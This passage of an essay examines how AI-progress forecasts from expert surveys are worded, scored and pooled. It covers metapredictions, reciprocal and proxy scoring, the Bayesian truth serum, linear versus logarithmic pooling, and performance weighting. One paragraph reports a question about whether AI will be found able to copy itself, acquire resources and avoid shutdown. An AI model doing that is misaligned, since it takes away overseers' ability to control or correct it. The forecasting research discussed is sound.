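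Connacher Murphy, one of the survey's authors, replied that respondents had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy said that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers less careful, and that other questions, including the one about AI's importance, covered a wider range. Some respondents, Murphy added, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

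Events since then support both sides. METR's 12-hour figure for February 2026 makes the programming part of the slow scenario look easy to achieve, although real freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks. The robots look harder. Bouchard pointed out that users of the forecasting website Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress in AI, didn't expect comparable household robots until 2032.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, defended the question on the grounds that the average expert gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most experts apparently didn't think it set the bar too high. Bouchard replied that nobody can tell from one version of a question how much its wording matters. That is correct, because an anchor that made people expect faster progress would also lower the figure for "slow". Tereick accepted that the survey might have included an option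 for progress that fell short of all three scenarios.

The institute could test how much the choice of scenarios influences forecasts by giving half of its respondents a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves. Any future closest to the new scenario would otherwise have been closest to "slow", so consistent forecasters would take the new scenario's probability entirely from "slow". If this half also gave lower probabilities to moderate and rapid progress than the other half did, the difference would show how much the extra scenario had influenced them.

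"Best match" solves the problem of gaps between scenarios, but it makes the results easy to misread. In the 2026 survey, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that this agreement would come by 2039, assuming it comes before 2100. Together, these give about a 20% chance by 2039. Yet in February the median expert had given a 20% chance to the rapid scenario by 2030, and that scenario also requires excellent robots.

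The two answers can be consistent if many of the worlds closest to "rapid" fall well short of its description. The chance that AI will write prize-winning novels and robots will work in any home by 2030 must therefore be lower than the economists' 14%. Murphy agreed to add the words "best matching" to LEAP's published results, which had left them out.

### Other anchors and the form of the answer

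The economic survey contained other possible anchors. It displayed a graph of past values next to each question about the economy, which the Forecasting Research Institute suggests may have kept forecasts too close to historical trends. It also showed respondents the probabilities that an earlier group of experts had given the same scenarios: 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid progress. The economists' average for moderate progress was 47.4%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the economists differed from the earlier group on the other two scenarios, but their answers were not fully independent of the earlier group's.

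The form of the answer can matter far more than such hints. Bouchard describes a survey, published by the institute in 2023, that asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. Because the second version changed both the format and the examples, the comparison doesn't show which had the greater effect.

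Murphy replied that estimating very small probabilities is a special measurement problem, different from the wording of scenarios, and that LEAP tests how its questions influence the answers. The distinction is reasonable because people who type whole percentages can easily distinguish 39% from 47%, but they have to write 0.00001% to express one chance in ten million, and few people have an intuition for a number that small. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the economists' scenario probabilities.

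This is a bigger problem for forecasts of catastrophe, many of which are only a few per cent. Experts and superforecasters may handle small numbers better than most people, and the median of 0.08% for slow progress by 2030 shows that many of them did use fractions of a per cent. But someone who enters 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, because both look small, will report a fivefold increase in risk even if she believes the risk rises a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand.

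## Forecasting what other experts will judge

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel first considered the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in the summer of 2025. The survey asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described the average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, although the survey hadn't asked for the chance of either. A forecast of what other people will judge or forecast is a metaprediction, and it can differ a good deal from the forecaster's own view of the future.

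Bouchard pointed out in November 2025 that a share of experts is not a probability, and compared the problem to an election. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, an expert who is barely confident that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is almost certain of it would both answer 30%.

The original report was inconsistent about what the question meant. Its summary says that respondents forecast "whether the average LEAP panelist will say" that progress was slow, moderate or rapid, which sounds like the probability of that judgment. The same paragraph gives 23% as the chance that the world will most closely match the rapid scenario. If the survey's designers switched between these meanings, some respondents probably did too.

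By 2 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the text to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard gives much of the credit to titotal, a pseudonymous critic who persuaded the institute of the error. The new wording matches the question, but nobody can tell which question each respondent thought they were answering.

### Three questions about rapid progress

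A survey can ask how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to say that progress was rapid, or how many of its members will say so. An example from titotal shows how far apart the answers can be. A forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of 23%. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance of calling it rapid if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" is therefore

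0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.361

or about 36%, although she believes that rapid progress has a probability of only 23%.

To recover someone's belief p from their forecast q of the panel's verdict, we need to know how reliable they think the panel is. If h is the chance that the panel says "rapid" when progress is rapid, and f is the chance that it says so when progress is not, then

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

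This also matters for the institute's survey of economists, which asked for the probability that a panel would judge each scenario to be the best match. Suppose an economist answered 14% for rapid progress, the group's average, and thought h was 90% and f was 5%. His own probability of rapid progress would be (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or about 11%. The gap is small because he trusts the panel more than titotal's forecaster does.

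To forecast a share, she also has to consider how many panelists will agree. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and she expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. Her best answer then depends on how the institute scores it. Under squared error, she should give the mean, which is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 members. Under absolute error, meaning the plain distance between forecast and result, she should give the median. That is 13, because she thinks there is a 77% chance that exactly 13 members will choose "rapid". (titotal's own answers, 20 and 11, are slightly lower.)

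| What the survey asks for | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that progress will be rapid | 23% |
| Probability that the panel will say it was rapid | 36% |
| Share of the panel that will say so, under squared error | 37% |
| Share of the panel that will say so, under absolute error | 23% |

The first and last answers match only by coincidence. If she had expected 5 members instead of 13 to choose "rapid" in a world without rapid progress, the last answer would have been 9%.

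Bouchard asked how anyone could get a probability out of such a question, and gave the example of an Icelandic volcano. If a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the volcano has erupted, the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% might therefore answer 100%, and someone who puts it at 49% might answer 0%, which are the best answers under absolute error. Under squared error, which the institute uses, the best answer is the expected share, so these two people would do best to answer 51% and 49%. The expected share is the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will say "yes", and it is also the probability of the event if the panelists always recognise the truth.

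So reading the 23% as a kind of probability is defensible if respondents worked out the mean and trusted the panel. Few probably did that calculation during the survey. Those who gave their own probability of rapid progress answered the wrong question, but their answers are closer to what a finance ministry official wants to know.

### Why ask about the panel at all?

Connacher Murphy defended the question by saying that it lets the institute reward accurate answers. People will disagree in 2030 about whether progress was slow, moderate or rapid, because no instrument can measure it, and they will disagree more if AI is writing excellent novels while robots still struggle with dishwashers. A vote of the panel gives a definite result, so the institute can score the forecasts and find out who forecasts well.

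The question also makes a stubborn panelist more useful, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict that most of his colleagues won't. But a single number combines a forecaster's opinion of AI with her opinion of the panel. If she answers 50%, she may trust the panel completely and be unsure about AI, or she may be certain that AI will stall and expect half the panel to call progress rapid out of enthusiasm.

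A better survey would ask respondents for their own probability of each scenario and for the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice. The institute could score only the forecast of the panel's choice, but the official needs the respondents' own probabilities. A large gap between the two would show that respondents don't trust the panel's judgement.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a broader case for metapredictions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for extreme risks, because it takes a long time to find out who was right. The three researchers propose also testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgements, including judgements about long-range scenarios. Murphy cited two methods of this kind, reciprocal scoring and proxy scoring, in the institute's defence.

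### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. The organiser can pay everyone immediately, even for a question that nobody will ever be able to settle. The organiser hopes that a forecaster who expects the others to look for the truth will look for it too.

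*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to show how rewarding agreement could go wrong. Three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them settle on any one of these numbers, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, the others can win only by doing it too.

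This argument assumes that everyone who does the work expects it to lead to the same answer. That is a strong assumption for AI, since the economists in the institute's survey disagreed widely even after hours of work. A forecaster who knows this has to guess where the other group's median will fall, and her own research may not help much.

Karger and colleagues also give a model in which a forecaster cares about being right as well as about the prize. Her best report is a weighted average,

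report = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. In their model, each forecaster has one unbiased piece of evidence and expects the others' evidence to centre on the same value. The two estimates are then equal, and she reports what she believes. If they differ, the prize pulls her away from her own view. Suppose she gives rapid progress a probability of 40%, expects the others to average 10%, and cares twice as much about the prize as about the truth. She will report (40 + 2 × 10)/3, or 20%.

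The same problem arises if she has evidence that the other group lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organisers also have to guard against laziness and friends on opposite teams agreeing on answers in advance.

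To test whether the incentive works, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of COVID-19 cases in New York. They told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcomes, a second group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, the panel group did slightly worse than the outcome group (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than the control group (−0.32).

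People put about as much effort into predicting the superforecasters' answers as into predicting the events themselves. But the questions concerned events a few weeks away, with plenty of past data. The 17 superforecasters were also more accurate than any other group on the main measure, so matching their answers was a good way to be right. Nobody has shown that any panel is equally reliable about AI in 2030.

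In a second study, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 in August 2020. They also estimated the number of deaths under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a ban on indoor dining. These estimates can't be checked against events, because the country would not try each policy separately. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). Later research agreed with them on some points, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But it found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The forecasters had considered a stricter version of these orders than most American states used.

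The forecasters' estimates of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The 2020 total was still within the range the forecasters thought possible, close to their 75th percentile. But reciprocal scoring would have rewarded their shared optimism, and a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would have earned less than one who predicted 280,000.

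Most forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, typically differing from their true belief by about 15%.

### Proxy scoring

Proxy scoring compares a forecast with an estimate of the event's probability instead of waiting for the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, give the example of whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Few forecasters would wait that long to be paid. They therefore use a version of Brier's rule in which higher scores are better,

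score = 1 − (y − t)²

where y is the forecast and t is the proxy, a number that stands in for the outcome. A forecaster who doesn't know t maximises her expected score by reporting the average value she expects it to have. The rule therefore rewards honesty if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability. Any single value of the proxy can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out.

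Witkowski and colleagues made their proxy from the forecasters' own answers. They averaged the answers to get a, then calculated a²/[a² + (1 − a)²], which moves the average further from 50%. For example, an average of 70% becomes a proxy of 84%. They adjusted the average because several people with separate evidence for the same answer together have stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

They tested the method on data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament about world events, by trying to identify the more accurate forecaster in each of 210 pairs. With 30 questions, they estimated that proxy scores identify the better forecaster about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome scores. A score based on a single outcome favours whoever gave what happened the highest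 probability, possibly by luck, while the proxy usually lies between 0 and 1 and is less erratic.

Proxy scores could help organisers choose forecasters for an AI survey. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, says it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistent skill from a few lucky guesses. Proxy scores could give some indication of skill while those questions are still open.

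These scores are less suitable for deciding who is right about AI. Suppose the true probability of some AI disaster is 50%, but the crowd's average is 20%. The proxy is then about 6%. A forecaster who says 10% scores almost 1, while one who correctly says 50% scores 0.81. An organiser who used these scores to choose whom to listen to would drop the more accurate forecaster.

### Rewarding surprisingly common opinions

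In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Predictions earn points for accuracy. An answer earns the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so it scores higher when it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose a panel predicts on average that 20% of its members will choose "rapid", 60% "moderate" and 20% "slow", and the actual shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. Members who chose "rapid" score ln(30/20), or 0.41. Those who chose "moderate" score ln(50/60), or −0.18, and those who chose "slow" score 0.

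The method encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects rapid progress will usually think that view is more common than her colleagues do. From her point of view, "rapid" is therefore the answer whose popularity the panel is most likely to underestimate, so that is her best answer. This reasoning assumes that people start from similar background beliefs, which may not be true of a panel that includes both enthusiasts and sceptics.

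*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes experiments in which people said whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and people became more truthful when they were paid according to their scores. In an AI survey, the method would discourage experts from exaggerating to attract attention, but it would not show whether their sincere opinions were correct.

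*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to look for the correct answer. Its method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it. Most Americans in the study said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because it is a large and famous city in that state. Those who said it isn't tended to know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also expected to be outnumbered.

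To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know these figures but not which case is real. If they initially think both cases are equally likely, those who say yes will predict 78% yes votes, and those who say no will predict 66%. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, only 60% actually say yes, and the average prediction is about 73%. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets 40% of the vote when people expected about 27%, which makes it surprisingly popular.

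Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. It was also useful for judging art prices. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they tend to guess low when they don't recognise one. The average professional had about a 30% chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time. The method in effect classed a work as above $30,000 once about 25% of the professionals said it was.

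A majority of AI experts might dismiss rapid progress for a similar reason, because they all know that dramatic forecasts about technology usually fail. If 30% of the experts chose it when the panel expected 20%, the method would select rapid progress. The gap could mean that some experts know something their colleagues don't, or that the panel misjudged how fashionable the idea had become.

Somebody could already know a state capital or the price of an artwork, but nobody knows what AI will be like in 2030. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can find only the answer best supported by the available evidence, which may be incomplete or misleading. They suggest asking which outcome is more likely "given current evidence". The method also selects an answer without giving its probability, so the official still wouldn't know whether to plan for a 51% chance or a 95% chance. An activist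 on the panel could help a favourite scenario win by dishonestly predicting that few others will choose it. Prelec and colleagues would use the truth serum's payments to discourage this.

### What a later panel can correct

All of these methods can fail if a whole panel shares an error, for instance because everyone relies on the same flawed measurements. Keeping two teams apart doesn't help if they read the same sources.

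The question about 2030 is better protected against this than reciprocal or proxy scoring. Those methods usually compare a forecast with others made at about the same time, by people who know no more about the future. The panel in 2030 will have seen what happened. If most of its members expected household robots by then and there are none, they can vote accordingly, and a forecaster who disagreed with them in 2025 could still be rewarded.

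Experts can misjudge what counts as rapid even in hindsight. People who have used AI every day for five years may find its abilities ordinary and choose "moderate" for a world that would have astonished them in 2025. Changes in the panel's membership could also affect the result. If sceptics lose interest and leave, the remaining members may be more likely to choose "rapid", and a forecaster who predicted this would score well without knowing anything more about AI. The institute could check for both effects by asking people who were never on the panel to compare the same written scenarios with the evidence from 2030.

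## Combining the probabilities of people who disagree

An official who asks several experts about AI will usually get several different probabilities, and she still has to decide what to believe. Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. The best way to do it depends on what each person's belief is evidence of. An expert's 40% for rapid progress reflects what she has read and seen, what she assumed beforehand and how well she reasons.

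Suppose two engineers at different companies have seen different confidential test results, and each puts the chance of rapid progress at 70%. Their combined evidence supports a higher figure, about 84% if 50% was a reasonable estimate before either saw the results. If both had read the same public report instead, the second estimate would add little to the first.

### Trusting two experts at once

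If the official fully trusts one expert, she can simply adopt that expert's probability. Philosophers write this deference principle as

C(r | A = x) = x

Here r is a claim such as "AI progress will be rapid", A is the expert's probability for r, and C is the official's. The official's probability for r, given that the expert's is x, is also x.

The principle can fail when the official applies it to two experts. In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow imagines two forecasters, Al and Bert. The official wants to adopt Al's probability if she hears only from Al, Bert's if she hears only from Bert, and a weighted average if she hears from both. Gallow proves that she can't consistently do all three unless she is certain that Al and Bert will agree.

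A simple case shows why. Suppose she knows that each man will say either 1/3 or 2/3, and she has heard only that Al says 2/3. Her probability should be 2/3. But it must also equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after hearing from Bert, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If Bert says 2/3, she will stay at 2/3, and if he says 1/3, she will lower her probability. The average can be 2/3 only if she is certain that Bert will also say 2/3.

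Gallow would have someone who consults two experts, Al and Bert, defer fully to neither. If Al says 1/3 and she thinks Bert is equally likely to say 1/3 or 2/3, she can expect to end up at 1/3 if they agree and 1/2 if they don't, so for now she should be at the average of the two, about 42%. An official who has read only one expert's forecast should therefore already allow for what others might say. Another option is to rank the experts and defer to Al whatever Bert says.

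Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, extend the proof to more ways of combining forecasts. They find it odd that whether she can trust Al should depend on facts about Bert. This seems less odd if fully trusting Al means expecting that nobody else's opinion will, on average, move her away from Al's.

### When equals disagree

Experts face a similar problem when they disagree. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 a person and the other gets $45. They have the same evidence and are equally good at arithmetic, so each seems to have as much reason to doubt her own answer as her friend's. Conciliationists conclude that each should move her opinion towards the other's.

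The philosopher Thomas Kelly has argued instead for holding to the better argument, the one that the shared evidence supports. If one friend has calculated correctly, the other's mistake gives her no reason to change her answer. The weakness of this advice is that the friend who made the mistake will also think she calculated correctly.

Two people who disagree about how much each person owes on a shared bill can check the sum. If one of them gets $450 a person, and that is more than the whole bill, the other can safely ignore that answer. Two experts who disagree about AI in 2100 have no such check. This strengthens the case for moving their probabilities towards each other, provided each has good reason to think the other is reliable on this question.

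A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes lasting disagreement look even stranger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities must end up agreeing once their current opinions and their rationality are common knowledge. The paper notes that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice. If two experts know each other's views on AI and still disagree, they may have started from different assumptions, or at least one may doubt the other's reasoning.

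### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Linear pooling is a weighted average of probabilities. For n people with weights w that add up to 1, the pooled probability of an event E is

P(E) = w₁P₁(E) + w₂P₂(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E)

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

P(E) = k × P₁(E)^w₁ × P₂(E)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(E)^wₙ

This formula applies to each possibility in a partition, and k is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. For a yes/no question with equal weights, logarithmic pooling means taking the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p).

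| Property | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| If everyone holds the same probabilities, the pool does too | Yes | Yes |
| The result for an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event | Yes | No |
| Pooling before or after everyone learns the same evidence gives the same result | No | Yes |
| Events that everyone considers independent stay independent | No | No |
| One person's zero forces the result to zero | No | Yes |

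The second property matters for sets of scenarios. Suppose one expert gives slow progress 80%, moderate 10% and rapid 10%, while another gives slow 10%, moderate 80% and rapid 10%. Both put rapid progress at 10%, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool puts it at 15%, because multiplying the experts' probabilities reduces the share given to the two scenarios they disagree about. If the survey had merged slow and moderate progress into one category, the logarithmic pool would also have given 10%.

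Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that when there are more than two possibilities, only linear pooling has both of the first two properties. With linear pooling, a survey's designer can't change the result by splitting or merging scenarios. But it requires each person's weight to be the same for every event. Suppose one expert's probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress are 60%, 30% and 10%, and another's are 20%, 30% and 50%. If the official gives the first expert a weight of 80% on slow progress, 50% on moderate and 20% on rapid, and gives the second expert the remaining weight, the combined probabilities add up to 124%.

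Dietrich and List think linear pooling represents a group's opinions fairly but combines the group's evidence poorly. They favour logarithmic pooling when everyone has the same information. When people have private information, as the two engineers do, they favour multiplying the probabilities without the fractional powers.

In principle, the official could avoid these rules by treating the experts' answers as data and applying Bayes' theorem. She would need to know how likely these experts were to give these answers if progress is going to be rapid, and how likely if it isn't, but nobody has the records needed to estimate these probabilities. Baccelli and Stewart show in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that this calculation can give the same result as geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, but only under restrictive conditions.

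### Is it 12.6% or 1.8%?

In one study, a group sceptical about AI risk put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and a group concerned about the risk put it at 25%. The linear average is 12.6%. The logarithmic pool takes the square root of the product of the two groups' odds, 0.001/0.999 and 0.25/0.75. This gives odds of 0.0183, or a probability of 1.8%.

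| Weight on the concerned group | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 9.4% |

With equal weights, the linear average gives seven times the risk that the other rule does. To get 1.8% from a linear average, the official would have to give the concerned group only 7% of the weight. If she thought a risk above 5% justified an expensive safeguard, her choice of rule could determine whether the government bought it.

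The two rules also react differently when a group changes its estimate. If the sceptics lowered theirs from 0.1% to 0.01%, the linear average would hardly move, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.8% to 0.6%. If the concerned group doubled its estimate to 50%, the linear average would also double, to 25%, while the logarithmic pool would rise only to 3.1%.

Linear pooling makes sense if the official believes that one group is right but doesn't know which. She then has a 50% chance of facing a 25% risk and a 50% chance of facing a 0.1% risk, which averages to 12.6%. Logarithmic pooling makes more sense if she thinks both groups have misread the same evidence by similar factors, one overestimating the risk and the other underestimating it.

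This also affects how she should respond to news. Suppose everyone learns of a warning sign that is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The sceptics' probability rises to about 1% and the concerned group's to 77%. The logarithmic pool gives 15% whether she combines the groups before or after the warning. The linear pool gives 39% if she averages the new figures, but 59% if she updates her old average of 12.6%.

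For someone who thinks one of the two groups is right, 59% is the correct answer, although Dietrich and List count this kind of mismatch against linear pooling. The concerned group considered the warning more likely than the sceptics did, so its arrival is evidence for that group, whose weight should rise from 50% to 76% rather than stay fixed.

Another way to choose a pooling method is to start from a scoring rule. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* matches each proper scoring rule with a way of pooling. Linear pooling goes with Brier's rule and logarithmic pooling with the logarithmic rule. Under the yes/no version of Brier's rule, the 12.6% will beat the two groups' average score by 0.0155 whether or not the catastrophe happens. The 1.8% has the same kind of guarantee under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes a forecaster far more than Brier's rule does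 for saying 0.1% instead of 1% when the event happens. The official still has to decide which errors matter more to her.

### Where the two figures come from

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses the figures 0.001 and 0.25 to illustrate how little experts agree, and covers Dempster's rule, a way of combining independent evidence. In places Lohn describes the 0.25 as a probability of extinction, but the original question also counted a collapse in which the world's population stays below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

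The figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had all earlier put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

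The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the equal size of the groups doesn't show how common each view is. The official would have to justify giving each group half the weight. In a larger tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The medians of 0.1% and 25% are from the start of the project. By the end, they were 0.12% and 20%, which linear pooling combines into 10.1% and logarithmic pooling into 1.7%.

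Pooling all 22 initial forecasts separately gives 14.4% with the linear rule and 0.85% with the logarithmic one. The logarithmic figure is so low partly because two sceptics entered one chance in 100 million and one in a billion. One of those entries was a typing error for one in a million. Correcting it raises the logarithmic pool to about 1.2% and leaves the linear average at 14.4%. The smallest answers therefore need particularly careful checking when forecasts are pooled logarithmically.

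### Why the two groups stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the cause of the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments. One sceptic followed the conciliationists' advice and doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds".

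This kind of stubbornness is common but not universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. A "no" would narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 19, while a "yes" would widen it to about 30, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. On average, they expected the answer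 to remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI will cause severe harm, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. Both pooling rules combine those two figures into about 35%. The choice of rule matters so much for 2100 because the groups' odds for that date are hundreds of times apart.

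The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed to the many species that died out after humans arrived, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI.

Each group mainly trusted its own kind of expert. For the median sceptic, the most informative item on the list was learning that superforecasters had become more worried. For the concerned group, the second most informative was learning that several AI safety researchers had halved their estimates, which would not have moved the median sceptic at all. This fits Aumann's theorem, because people who doubt each other's reasoning need not converge. It also means that more discussion probably won't give the official a single number.

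### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

If the experts can't agree on whom to trust, the official could test them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, which he calls the classical model. It begins with test questions from the experts' field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for the answer. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true values will fall below her lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above her highest figure.

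Suppose there are 20 questions, so a perfect record would be 1, 9, 9 and 1. One expert's true values fall 2, 8, 8 and 2, and a colleague's fall 4, 6, 6 and 4. Cooke measures the mismatch as

I = Σ s ln(s/p)

where s is the share of true values in each interval and p is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the organiser compares 2 × 20 × I with a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The first expert scores 0.62 and her colleague 0.006. A higher score is better here, unlike the calibration score for rain forecasts.

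An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the organiser sets a range that covers all the experts' answers and calculates Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability of each of an expert's four intervals and r is that interval's share of the range. If the range is 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 25, 50 and 75 scores 0.37, and a colleague whose percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The organiser averages each expert's scores over all the questions.

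An expert's weight is her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration falls below a cutoff. If the information scores are typical, the first expert gets 0.62 × 0.37, or 0.23, and her colleague gets 0.006 × 1.15, or 0.007. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 97% and 3%. With a cutoff of 0.05, the colleague would get zero weight. A high information score doesn't make up for ranges that keep missing the true values. The organiser then uses these weights in a linear pool of the experts' answers to the real questions.

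### Sea level, and the record of performance weights

Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, used this method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level, because computer models of the ice were too limited to settle the question.

| Ice sheets' contribution by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
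|---|---|---|
| Warming of 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| Warming of 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The 95th percentile for sea-level rise in the warmer world was more than two metres, including the contributions from glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater. Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should consider a rise that large. Like the IPCC's projections, these forecasts are conditional on a given amount of warming.

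Nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, but researchers have tested whether performance weights help on questions with known answers. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017. When they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the studies. The decision scientist Robert Clemen had warned in 2008 that such comparisons make the method look better than it is, because the weights are fitted to those questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

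That is good evidence for the method, but the advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. An engineer choosing between two designs might welcome the extra precision, while someone worried mainly about the worst case might prefer equal weights, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the worst outcomes.

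### What could serve as a test for AI?

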